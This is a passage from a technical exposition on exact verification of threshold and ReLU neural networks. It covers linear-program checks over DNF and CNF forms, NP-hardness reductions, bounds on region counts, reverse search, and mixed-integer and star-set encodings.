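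For the rectangle [2.2, 2.8] × [0, 1], the single bit b₃ = 1 conflicts with X, because x₁ + x₂ is at least 2.2 there. One linear program therefore excludes eight of the 16 patterns. With two inputs, a conflict involves at most three bits, so with 50 first-layer units each conflict excludes at least an eighth of the 2⁵⁰ patterns. This limit doesn't help when there are more inputs than units. For an image with 784 pixels and a first layer of 64 units, the limit is 785 bits, but the layer has only 64.

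### A property that holds only by a tie

On the unit square [0, 1] × [0, 1], the network always outputs 1. The CNF from the previous section gives three cells on which the output is 0, and X has to miss all of them:

| Cell with output 0 | Inequalities that conflict | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 | −x₁ > 0 and x₁ ≥ 0 | 0 > 0 |
| x₂ < 0 and x₁ < 3 | −x₂ > 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 > 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ > 2 and x₁ < 3 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 > 0, 1 − x₁ ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 > 0 |

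Each sum is a contradiction only because one of its inequalities is strict. The corner (1, 1) lies exactly on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, and the output there is 1 only because unit 3 fires when its total is exactly zero. Along the left and bottom edges of the square, the output also depends on a unit firing at a total of exactly zero. The property would be false if the units fired only on positive totals, and a small rounding error in a weight could also make it false.

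Linear programming solvers normally accept only non-strict inequalities, but replacing ">" with "≥" in the last row of the table produces a feasible program with the solution (1, 1), which is not a counterexample. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) addresses this problem for a type of ReLU network. Its tool first solves the program with "≥". If it finds a solution, it looks for a point in the interior of the feasible set, or for a corner where none of the original strict inequalities holds with equality.

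A single linear program can also check this. It adds a variable s, requires the total of every strict inequality to be at least s, and maximizes s subject to s ≤ 1. The strict inequalities have a solution exactly when this maximum is positive. For the last row of the table, the maximum is 0, so the property holds.

Other methods do not resolve ties. Gokavarapu defines certificates only for non-strict inequalities, so these certificates cannot prove this property. Li and colleagues describe a threshold unit by two closed intervals that meet at zero, which allows either output when the total is zero. A solver using that description could report (1, 1) as a violation even though the network outputs 1 there.

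### The two hard pairings

Each form answers one of the two questions easily, but not the other:

| Property | K as a DNF | K as a CNF |
|---|---|---|
| Never 1 on X | one linear program per cell | as hard as unsatisfiability |
| Always 1 on X | as hard as unsatisfiability | one linear program per clause |

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula such as "(y₁ or y₂) and (y₁ or not y₂)" can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

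One can turn any such formula into a CNF network. For each variable yᵢ, the first layer has a unit that fires when xᵢ ≥ 1/2. The second layer has one OR unit for each bracket of the formula, and an AND unit combines their outputs. Let X be the box in which every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If some choice of values makes the formula true, setting xᵢ to 1 for "true" and 0 for "false" makes the network output 1. If the network outputs 1 anywhere in the box, the first layer's outputs at that point give values that make the formula true. So the network never outputs 1 on X if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for checking this on all CNF networks would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

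A two-variable formula with four clauses shows the difficulty: (y₁ or y₂), (y₁ or not y₂), (not y₁ or y₂) and (not y₁ or not y₂). Each clause rules out one quarter of the unit square. Together they rule out all of it, but any three leave a quarter where the output could still be 1. The clauses therefore can't be checked separately, unlike the cells of a DNF. Finding a point in K means choosing a compatible set of half-spaces, one from each clause, and there may be exponentially many combinations.

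The same argument works for a DNF network with its output reversed. The network has an AND unit for each clause, which fires when every literal in the clause is false, and an OR unit that combines the AND units. It outputs 1 exactly when the formula is false, so it outputs 1 on the whole box if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu's hardness result in the previous section left open whether a more regular form could remove the difficulty. The reduction shows that CNF or DNF helps with only one of the two questions.

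This asymmetry is well known in logic. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen ways of writing logical formulas by which questions can be answered in polynomial time for each. Polynomial time is enough to decide whether fixing some of the variables makes a DNF unsatisfiable, or whether it makes a CNF always true. Neither question has a polynomial-time method for the other form unless P = NP. The two questions correspond, respectively, to "never 1" and "always 1" on an input region that fixes some of the bits.

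Checking a logical term such as "y₁ and not y₂" against the fixed values is easy, because they conflict only if the term requires a different value for one of the fixed variables. Half-spaces can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible, as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ 2.2 do, so the geometric version needs linear programs.

Both properties are easy to check with both the DNF and the CNF, or with a complete table of bit patterns and outputs like the ten-row table for the example network. However, producing the two forms or the table from a trained network may take far more computation than the checks.

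### Exact bounds on a score

A score made of k weighted bits can take at most 2ᵏ different values, so some input in any non-empty region attains the maximum score for that region.

Suppose a score adds 3 points for an input in the triangle and 2 points for an input in H₄. There are four combinations:

| In the triangle | In H₄ | Score | An input |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | (2.5, 0) |
| no | yes | 2 | (4, 1) |
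| yes | no | 3 | (1, 0.5) |
| yes | yes | 5 | none |

Interval arithmetic, the method that gave the hospital score a bound of 7, treats the two bits separately and gives a bound of 5 here, which is too weak to prove that the score never exceeds 4. The linear program for a score of 5 is infeasible, because an input with that score would have the impossible bit pattern 1111. The true maximum is therefore 3, and the limit of 4 holds for every input.

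Interval arithmetic can sometimes match the linear programs if the input region is divided. Suppose X = [0, 4] × [0, 2] is cut at x₁ = 2.5. No point in the left part is in H₄, so the score there is at most 3. In the right part, x₁ + x₂ is at least 2.5, which excludes the triangle and leaves a maximum of 2. The tightness of the bound depends on the cut, whereas the linear program for the combination that scores 5 rules out that score without dividing the region.

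When all the weights are positive, one can prove an upper limit on the output by checking which cells overlap. For each group of cells whose weights add up to more than the limit, a linear program checks that the cells share no point in X. It is enough to check the groups that would no longer exceed the limit if any one cell were removed, because adding cells to a group with no shared point cannot create one.

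Negative weights make this harder. A bit with a negative weight gives a higher score when it is 0, so the search has to consider points outside that bit's cell. The condition for being outside a cell is a clause, which is a set of inequalities joined by "or". A point outside the triangle, for example, violates at least one of three inequalities, and each of these possibilities needs its own linear program.

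Lower limits have the same problem even when the weights are positive. If the score is the number of DNF cells that contain the input, then "the score is at least 1 on X" is equivalent to "always 1 on X", which is one of the hard pairings. Upper limits can also be hard. Removing the final AND unit from the satisfiability network and summing the outputs of its OR units gives a score equal to the number of true brackets, which can reach the total number of brackets exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

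A yes-or-no test of whether the score can exceed a given limit is enough to find the exact maximum. In the example, the candidates are 0, 2, 3 and 5. The score exceeds 2 at (1, 0.5) but cannot exceed 3, so the maximum is 3. With k bits, halving the list of candidates after each test takes about k tests, although each test may require many linear programs.

A ReLU network can output a continuous range of values, so halving the search interval alone only narrows down the maximum. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses this kind of search on the outputs of a ReLU controller, repeating yes-or-no checks until the remaining interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

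### The same checks in lattice networks

The yes-or-no checks in that search come from Ferlez and colleagues' tool, which applies the easy and hard pairings to two-level lattice networks. These are ReLU networks that compute the largest of M values, each the minimum of a group of linear functions. The output exceeds a limit b exactly when every function in at least one group exceeds b. The inputs that violate the upper limit therefore form a DNF with one cell per group, and the tool checks the cells one at a time.

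For a lower limit a, the output falls below a when every group contains at least one function below a, which is an intersection of unions. Expanding this into a union of intersections would produce 2ᴹ cells for M groups of two functions each. The tool instead lists the regions into which the functions' hyperplanes divide the input space. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of functions.

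Ferlez and colleagues tested the tool on 240 lattice networks with two inputs and between 256 and 16,384 neurons, each with one randomly chosen limit. On four cores, it settled all 240 cases in 17 seconds. With a time limit of 300 seconds, three general-purpose verifiers settled 193, 186 and 153 of them. The comparison favours the specialised tool, because most of the general verifiers could not read the lattice layout directly, so the researchers had to give them a flattened version with many unnecessary connections, which they call "highly sub-optimal". They also did not study how to convert an ordinary trained network into a lattice. The results therefore show that a known layout can help a verifier a lot, but not that converting other networks first would help.

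The time also depends on whether the property is true. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, say the run times of their earlier tool vary because it stops at the first region with a violation. The DNF check also stops at the first violation, so it may need only one cell to refute a property but has to go through every cell to prove one.

These experiments concern ReLU networks. For threshold networks in DNF or CNF, the checks remain an inference from Crespin's theorems. Li and colleagues' method includes threshold units, but it treats networks in general and does not rely on either layout. None of the three measures how the DNF and CNF checks perform on threshold networks.

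### Several regions, outputs or inputs

Many specifications are more complicated than a single convex region and a single output, but still reduce to linear programs. X does not have to restrict every input. In Albarghouthi's aircraft collision avoidance example, X restricts only three inputs, requiring the intruder to be slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft to be fast. Under these conditions, the network's score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500.

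If X is a union of convex regions, one can check each region separately, so p regions and q cells need at most p × q linear programs. Gokavarapu proves that certificates for the parts of a divided region together certify the whole region. Checking regions separately works only if X is already written as a union. If X is an intersection of clauses, even deciding whether it contains a point can be hard.

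Ferlez and colleagues point out that when each output of a network has its own limits, one can check every limit separately. Properties that combine outputs require more work. Suppose the heater controller has a second output that switches on a cooler at 24 degrees or above, and the two must never run together. The heater is on in two cells, t ≤ 18 and "t ≤ 22 and r ≤ −1", and the cooler is on in one, t ≥ 24. Combining the cooler's cell with each of the heater's gives −6 ≥ 0 and −2 ≥ 0, which are both false, so the property holds for all inputs. With more outputs, one has to check every way of picking one cell for each output, and the number of combinations is the product of the outputs' cell counts.

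Some properties compare two networks. Albarghouthi describes replacing an image classifier with a smaller one that should make the same predictions. Two threshold networks differ if some input lies in a cell where one outputs 1 and in a cell where the other outputs 0. If both the DNF and the CNF of each network are available, solving one linear program for each such pair of cells shows whether the networks agree on every input.

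Other properties compare two inputs to the same network. For example, an engineer might require that if the heater is off, it stays off when the temperature rises and the rate of change remains the same. The linear programs for this property have twice as many variables, with t and r for the original input and t′ and r′ for the warmer one, where t′ ≥ t and r′ = r. The controller violates the requirement if (t, r) lies in a cell with output 0 and (t′, r′) lies in a cell with output 1. It has two cells of each kind, so there are four linear programs, one for each pair. All four are infeasible, so the controller meets the requirement.

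A robustness specification might require that any two inputs in X within a distance ε of each other get the same output. If X is convex and the network gives both outputs somewhere in X, the network violates this specification for every positive ε, because X contains arbitrarily close points on opposite sides of a boundary. A useful specification has to stay away from the boundaries, for example by considering only small changes to chosen inputs, as Albarghouthi does.

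### Properties that linear inequalities cannot express

Albarghouthi describes a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum and should respect the conservation of energy, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. This condition is not linear, because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. If the network's outputs are weighted sums of threshold bits, the predicted state is constant on each cell, and so is its energy. Checking the condition would still require minimising the current energy over the cell, and that energy is a curved function.

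Some of his other examples have no obvious description by inequalities. A sentiment classifier should not change its answer when someone replaces a word with a synonym, and a malware detector should recognise a program whose code has changed but whose behaviour has not. If there are only a few synonyms, one can run the network on every version of the sentence, but nobody can list all programs that behave the same way.

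A curved input region can be enclosed in a flat-sided one. A proof for the larger region also covers the original, but a counterexample may lie in the added part. For instance, the example network outputs 0 on the whole disc of radius 0.6 around (2.3, 0.6), because the disc touches neither the triangle nor H₄. The smallest square around the disc with sides parallel to the axes is [1.7, 2.9] × [0, 1.2]. Its corner (1.7, 0) is in the triangle, so the check finds a counterexample outside the disc. Adding the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.05, which every point of the disc satisfies, cuts off that corner. The linear programs for both cells are then infeasible, which proves the property for the cut square and therefore for the disc.

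## How many regions there are and what it costs to list them

Most trained networks are in neither DNF nor CNF. One can still verify such a network exactly by finding every first-layer bit pattern that some input in X produces and running the later layers on each. A first layer of 20 units has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns, but when the network has few input variables, most of them are geometrically impossible.

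### Counting the cells

Suppose we draw lines one at a time on a plane, which starts as one region. The kth line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so they cut it into at most k pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the kth line adds at most k regions. Twenty lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions.

The same argument works in m dimensions. Let R(n, m) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make. The earlier hyperplanes cut the newest one into at most R(n − 1, m − 1) pieces, because it is itself a space of one dimension less. This gives

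R(n, m) = R(n − 1, m) + R(n − 1, m − 1),

and since a single region exists before the first cut, the solution is

R(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m).

For n = 20 units, the bound is 211 regions with two inputs and 616,666 with ten. For a fixed number of inputs m, it grows roughly like nᵐ/m!, as Ferlez and Shoukry note in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the bound is 2ⁿ, which is the total number of activation patterns, so it rules none of them out.

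For the example network with four hidden units, the bound is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions. The lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 3 are parallel, so they never cross and the network has only ten regions. These are the ten patterns in the earlier table.

### Cells with no interior

This formula counts regions that have an interior, but some cells of a threshold network are flat. If one unit fires when t ≥ 20 and another when t ≤ 20, the pattern 11 occurs only at t = 20.

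The bound covers these cells too. Suppose we choose one point in each non-empty cell and raise every unit's constant by a small ε > 0. Totals of zero or more become positive, and negative totals stay negative if ε is smaller than the size of every negative total at the chosen points. Such an ε exists because there are finitely many of these totals. Each point therefore keeps its bit pattern but now lies strictly inside its cell. So the original network has no more non-empty cells than the shifted network has regions with an interior, and the shifted network has at most R(n, m) such regions. In the example, the shifted units fire when t ≥ 20 − ε and when t ≤ 20 + ε. They divide the line into three intervals, the maximum for two boundaries in one dimension. For units that fire only on positive totals, the same argument works if we lower the constants instead.

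### Listing the cells with a tree

A simple algorithm finds the cells by adding one hyperplane at a time. It starts with X as the only cell and stores a point inside it. For each new unit, it goes through the current cells and does the following:

1. It evaluates the unit at the cell's stored point. This shows that the part of the cell on that side of the hyperplane is non-empty.
2. It solves a linear program to find out whether the cell also has points on the other side.
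3. If there are none, the cell stays whole and gains one bit. If there are some, the cell splits in two, and the solution of the linear program becomes the stored point of the new part.

The cells form a tree in which every branch is non-empty, so the algorithm never explores the descendants of an impossible pattern. The linear program needs the extra variable s from the previous section if any inequalities are strict.

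Listing the example network's activation patterns on the rectangle X = [1.5, 2.8] × [0, 1] takes five linear programs. Let the first stored point be (2, 0.5). Units 1 and 2 fire there, and two linear programs show that they fire on all of X. Unit 3 is silent at (2, 0.5), but the third linear program gives the point (1.5, 0), where unit 3 fires, so the cell splits. Unit 4 is silent at both stored points, and one linear program for each cell shows that it stays silent. The two cells therefore have patterns 1100 and 1110. The output unit gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so the stored point (1.5, 0) is a counterexample to "never 1 on X". The DNF gave the same point in the previous section, but this method doesn't need the DNF.

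The number of linear programs is easy to bound. Before the kth unit there are at most R(k − 1, m) cells, and each needs one linear program. Adding these numbers up for all n units gives at most

C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, m + 1).

With 20 units, this is 1,350 linear programs for two inputs and 784,625 for ten.

### Reverse search

A program that builds the tree level by level has to store a whole level of cells at once. Following one branch at a time takes less memory, because the program stores only that branch and the side branches it hasn't visited yet. Reverse search, which Avis and Fukuda published in 1996, needs to store little more than the hyperplanes and the current cell.

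Reverse search moves between neighbouring cells, which are separated by a single hyperplane. It starts with a home cell and a rule that leads from any other cell to a neighbour one step closer to home. One such rule follows the straight line from a fixed point in the current cell to a fixed point in the home cell and stops in the next cell. If the line crosses several hyperplanes at the same point, the rule must also break the tie. Each step crosses one of the hyperplanes that separate the current cell from home, so repeating the rule always leads home.

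The search follows this rule backwards. At each cell, it tests the neighbours and enters one only if the rule leads from that neighbour back to the current cell. After exploring everything beyond that neighbour, it uses the rule to return. Because the rule gives each cell only one step towards the starting cell, the search visits each cell exactly once and needs no list of visited cells.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration of Arrangement* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2024) studies the related problem of listing the points where the hyperplanes meet. For this problem, the amount reverse search stores is on the order of the number of hyperplanes times the number of dimensions, while a method that keeps every point stores on the order of that amount per point. Twenty hyperplanes in ten dimensions can meet at 184,756 points, so reverse search would store roughly 200 numbers and the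 other method roughly 37 million.

Ferlez and Shoukry use reverse search to visit only regions with an interior. That is enough for ReLU networks, because their outputs are continuous and cannot jump on a boundary. But a threshold network can fire at t = 20 and nowhere else, and this search would miss that point. The tree handles such cells correctly because its linear programs track which inequalities are strict.

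### Depth adds almost nothing to the cost

Later layers create no new boundaries, so once the cells are known, the verifier needs to run those layers only once per bit pattern, which takes little computation. For a fixed number of inputs m, exact verification of a threshold network of any depth therefore takes a number of linear programs that grows only polynomially with the width of the first layer, roughly like nᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1)!. Each program has m variables besides s, and about one inequality per first-layer unit in addition to those of X, so solving it also takes polynomial time.

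The result covers every property in the previous section that concerns a single convex region and the network's outputs on it. We can check both "never 1" and "always 1" from the list of patterns, so the two hard pairings are no longer hard when there are few inputs. A score can also have negative weights, because it is a known number on each cell and its exact maximum is the largest of these numbers. The result doesn't conflict with the satisfiability reduction, which uses one input per variable and therefore needs many inputs.

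In a threshold network with a single input, n first-layer units make at most n + 1 cells, regardless of the later layers. In a ReLU network, later layers can further divide the regions made by earlier ones. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the number of regions that grows like n^(mL), where n is the largest layer width, m is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. With one input and ten hidden layers of 100 units, the bound is on the order of 10²⁰, compared with at most 101 cells for a threshold network of the same shape.

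They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output, even with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. The same problem is not NP-hard for threshold networks unless P = NP, because checking the n + 1 cells takes polynomial time.

But threshold networks may have to be very wide. Khalife and colleagues' result on boundaries implies that a threshold network needs a first-layer unit for every step of a staircase function. A deep ReLU network, by contrast, can produce exponentially many linear pieces from few units. A bound that is polynomial in the size of a threshold network can therefore still be large, because the network itself may be very large.

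### Region enumeration for ReLU networks

Ferlez and Shoukry worked out the fixed-dimension argument for two kinds of ReLU network. The first has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, as a threshold unit does, and within a region the network computes one linear function plus a constant. Their algorithm lists the regions by reverse search and solves one linear program per region for each limit on the output. Leaving aside the time needed to solve the linear programs, its running time is at most proportional to nᵐ⁺² for fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, or n⁴ with two inputs.

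The second kind is the lattice network from the previous section, which computes the largest of several minimums of linear functions. For this kind, the algorithm uses the hyperplanes on which two of the N linear functions are equal, and there are N(N − 1)/2 of these for one output. Within a region, the functions stay in the same order by value, and that order determines which function gives the output. The amount of computation grows faster, as N to the power 2m + 3 for m inputs, or N⁷ for two inputs. In the paper's tests on two-input lattice networks, the time to list the regions grew nearly in proportion to the number of regions.

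The caveat about size that applies to threshold networks also applies to lattice networks. Some deep ReLU networks have exponentially many linear pieces, and a lattice network for the same function would need a separate linear function for each distinct piece. Verification would then take time polynomial in the size of the lattice network, but that network would be exponentially large.

### Why no method is fast on every network

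Verification means deciding whether some input in X gives an output that violates the specification. If the number of input variables can grow, this problem is NP-complete even for very simple ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

Katz and colleagues claimed this result in the 2017 paper that introduced the ReLU verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

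The first half has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself as the short proof, but they did not show that such an input can always be written briefly, since a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on, and a linear program can then check whether a matching input exists. This also supplies the step missing from the earlier argument, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of limited length.

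The second half has to show that the problem is hard, by turning logical formulas into networks. A small part of each network was supposed to accept an input only if it lies close to 0 or 1, so that it can stand for "false" or "true". It computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) and accepted results between 0 and ε. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so the network accepts an input halfway between the two. In fact it accepts every number from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced this part with

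ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired the part in a different way.

Verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network can encode a formula with v variables and three literals per clause by summing |xᵢ − 1/2| over all variables and subtracting ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's literals) for every clause. When every xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, each variable contributes at most 1/2, and only when it is 0 or 1. At those values, each false clause subtracts 1. The output can therefore reach v/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. With more layers, the problem stays hard even if every weight and constant is either zero, a single fixed positive number or a single fixed negative number.

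*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), the longer version of their paper, extends the proof of membership in NP from ReLU to all units whose output consists of finitely many linear pieces. The definition allows jumps between pieces, so it includes threshold units, and the problem is therefore in NP for threshold networks as well. The satisfiability reduction from the previous section shows that it is also NP-hard.

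The proof also shows that verification is easy when a network has few ReLU units. With k units, there are 2ᵏ lists of on and off states, so 2ᵏ linear programs are enough to verify the network, however many inputs it has.

### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

For a network with n units and m inputs, a bound like nᵐ is polynomial for every fixed m but quickly becomes useless as m grows. A bound like 2ᵐ × n³ would be far better. With 100 units and ten inputs, nᵐ is 10²⁰, while 2ᵐ × n³ is about a billion. Froese and colleagues show that such an improvement is very unlikely for ReLU networks, even with one hidden layer. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem with k variables and three literals per clause in 2 to the power o(k) steps, where o(k) grows more slowly than k. Under this assumption, the exponent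 of n in the running time of any general method has to grow in proportion to m, so listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method.

The proof starts from a graph problem. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, can one choose a node of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen nodes? Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a ReLU network with only k inputs, one per colour. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a choice exists, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

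Their result is about ReLU networks, but a similar construction works with threshold units. Number the nodes with a Sidon set, which is a set of positive whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Then build a score as follows:

- For each node with number v and colour i, one unit fires when xᵢ ≥ v and another when xᵢ ≤ v. Their sum minus 1 is 1 if xᵢ = v and 0 otherwise.
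- For each edge between a node v of colour i and a node w of colour j, two more units test in the same way whether xᵢ + xⱼ = v + w.

Each colour and each pair of colours can add at most 1 to the score. The score reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 only if every input equals the number of a node of its colour and every sum of two inputs matches an edge. Since no two pairs of nodes have the same sum, that edge joins exactly the two chosen nodes. So the score can exceed k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 if and only if the graph contains the required choice of nodes. Under the same hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must therefore also grow with the number of inputs when verifying a bounded-output property of threshold networks. Narrow intervals around the whole numbers would work just as well as the flat cells.

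### Random noise does not remove the difficulty

Hard examples like these depend on carefully chosen weights, but Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that verification remains hard when the weights are slightly random. An adversary picks a network, and then every weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise. If an exact verifier had a polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, randomised algorithms could solve all problems in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048.

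The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every choice of values. Soltanalian builds a network with four ReLU units per clause whose maximum output is (q − u)/3, where q is the number of clauses and u is the smallest possible number of false clauses. The limit in the specification lies halfway between the two cases, q/60 from each. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to q, but it almost always stays below q/60, so the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−q/8). A fast verifier would therefore still distinguish the two kinds of formula.

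The work is a technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text, so it deserves an independent check. The result applies to worst-case networks and does not cover typical trained ones. Soltanalian also notes that it does not rule out fast algorithms when the number of inputs is fixed.

The proof does not carry over directly to threshold networks. It relies on a small change in a ReLU network's weights changing its output only a little at every input, whereas a threshold unit's output can jump from 0 to 1. Still, noisy threshold networks don't look any easier. In the satisfiability network from the previous section, each OR unit's total is at least 1/2 away from zero. With three literals per clause, that is about 500 times the typical effect of such noise, so the OR units would almost always work as before. Combined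 with the same formulas, this suggests a similar result for threshold scores but does not prove it.

### What "small" means in practice

The cost of listing the cells depends mainly on the number of inputs and the width of the first layer. The table gives the largest possible number of cells:

| First-layer units | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 21,700 | 616,666 |
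| 50 | 1,276 | 2.4 million | 13 billion |
| 100 | 5,051 | 79 million | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10²³ |

Searching the tree can take many more linear programs than there are cells. With 100 units and two inputs, it may take up to 166,750 linear programs to find at most 5,051 cells. In the worst case, a computer that solves a thousand linear programs per second needs about three minutes for a network with 100 first-layer units and two inputs, and about two weeks with five inputs. With 50 units, it needs about five hours for five inputs and more than a year and a half for ten. Several computers can share the work because separate branches of the tree do not depend on each other, but this only divides the time by the number of computers.

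These figures cover the whole input space, but a specification often concerns much less of it. If X fixes seven of ten sensor readings, the inputs can vary in only three dimensions. For 100 first-layer units, the maximum number of cells then falls from 1.9 × 10¹³ to 166,751.

A small X also helps because many hyperplanes miss it. If X is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact smallest and largest total of each first-layer unit, and a unit whose total does not change sign always gives the same bit. Only the other units can split X. For a network that takes 784-pixel images and has 64 first-layer units, the bound over all images is 2⁶⁴ patterns. If each pixel varies only slightly and just 12 units can change their output, there are at most 2¹² = 4,096 patterns to check. With 40 such units there could be about a trillion, and the verifier would need a way to rule out many patterns at once.

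## Solvers that search for a violation without listing every region

A conflict between a few bits can rule out many bit patterns at once, so a verifier does not have to check a trillion patterns one by one.

Four exact methods for threshold units use this idea to different degrees: mixed-integer programming, star sets, SMT solving and SAT solving. The first three accept real-valued inputs, but SAT solving requires inputs with finitely many possible values.

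### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a threshold network, each unit gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and linear inequalities tie it to the unit's total.

Take unit 3 of the example network, which fires when z = 2 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, and let X be the rectangle [1.5, 2.8] × [0, 1]. On X, z lies between −1.8 and 0.5. The inequalities for the bit b₃ are

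z ≥ −1.8(1 − b₃) and z ≤ 0.5b₃.

If b₃ is 1, the first inequality requires z ≥ 0 and the second holds everywhere on X. If b₃ is 0, the first holds everywhere and the second requires z ≤ 0. Such constraints are called big-M inequalities because many formulations use one large number M in place of constants such as 1.8 and 0.5.

When z is exactly zero, these inequalities allow either value of b₃, although the unit fires. A reported violation may therefore be false. A proof of the property is still valid, because the program allows every pattern that occurs. A common remedy is to require z ≤ −ε when b₃ is 0, for some small ε > 0, but then no value of b₃ is possible for inputs with z between −ε and 0, so a proof does not cover them.

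The extra variable s from the section on linear programs avoids both problems. One replaces the second inequality with z ≤ 1.5b₃ − s, requires s ≤ 1, and maximizes s. The new inequality means z ≤ −s when b₃ is 0 and holds everywhere on X when b₃ is 1. If the inequalities of all first-layer units use the same s, a violation exists exactly when the maximum of s is positive.

Later layers are easier because their inputs are bits. The example's output unit fires when b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + 3b₄ is at least 5/2. The sum is a whole number, so the unit fires at 3 or more and does not fire at 2 or less, and neither condition needs a strict inequality. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) uses this rounding to remove all real-valued variables from its encoding of networks with two-valued weights and inputs.

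The solver first lets every bit take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the program into an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed program is infeasible, no pattern can violate the property. Otherwise the solver picks a bit with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and repeats the process in each branch. If a branch's program is infeasible, the solver discards every pattern in that branch.

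Tight constants help the solver eliminate branches early. If b₃ is 1/2, the first inequality above requires z ≥ −0.9, which still excludes part of X. With 1,000 in place of 1.8, it would require only z ≥ −500, which excludes nothing.

### Fewer binary variables for units with many steps

Some units have more than two output levels. A fan controller might have four speeds, each for a different temperature range. The simplest encoding, called one-hot, uses one binary variable per range and requires exactly one of these variables to be 1.

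Li and colleagues adapt a method by Vielma and Nemhauser that needs only about log₂ κ binary variables for κ ranges. For four ranges, it uses two bits, g₁ and g₂, and gives the ranges the codes 00, 01, 11 and 10. Each range also has a weight μᵢ ≥ 0, and the weights add up to 1. If range i runs from vᵢ₋₁ to vᵢ and has output γᵢ, the constraints are

μ₁v₀ + μ₂v₁ + μ₃v₂ + μ₄v₃ ≤ z ≤ μ₁v₁ + μ₂v₂ + μ₃v₃ + μ₄v₄,

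output = μ₁γ₁ + μ₂γ₂ + μ₃γ₃ + μ₄γ₄.

Further inequalities use each bit to eliminate the ranges whose codes differ in that bit. For the first bit, these are μ₁ + μ₂ ≤ 1 − g₁ and μ₃ + μ₄ ≤ g₁. If both bits are 1, the first eliminates ranges 1 and 2, and the second eliminates ranges 1 and 4. This leaves μ₃ = 1, so z lies between v₂ and v₃ and the output is γ₃.

With 32 ranges, the method needs five binary variables instead of 32. For an ordinary threshold unit it needs one instead of two, but the big-M encoding also needs only one. Li and colleagues report a 50% saving for a ReLU network with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 units because they compare their encoding with a one-hot encoding, which needs two variables per unit. The larger savings matter mainly for the staircases they use to enclose smooth units.

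They want few binary variables because they aim to run part of the search on Ising machines, special hardware that looks for good settings of a limited number of such variables. Seven of the nine authors work at a quantum-computing company in Beijing, so they have a commercial interest in this hardware. The encoding also works in ordinary solvers.

### Star sets

Star sets follow a whole set of inputs through the network. A star consists of a centre c, a matrix V and a list of linear inequalities on a vector α. It represents all points c + Vα for which α satisfies the inequalities. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, describe how to use stars with step units:

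1. Write the input region as a star.
2. Apply the layer's weights and constants to c and V. The inequalities on α stay the same.
3. For each unit whose total can be on either side of the step, split the star in two by adding an inequality to each copy. Then replace the total with the unit's output in each copy.
4. Repeat for the next layer, and finally compare the resulting stars with the specification.

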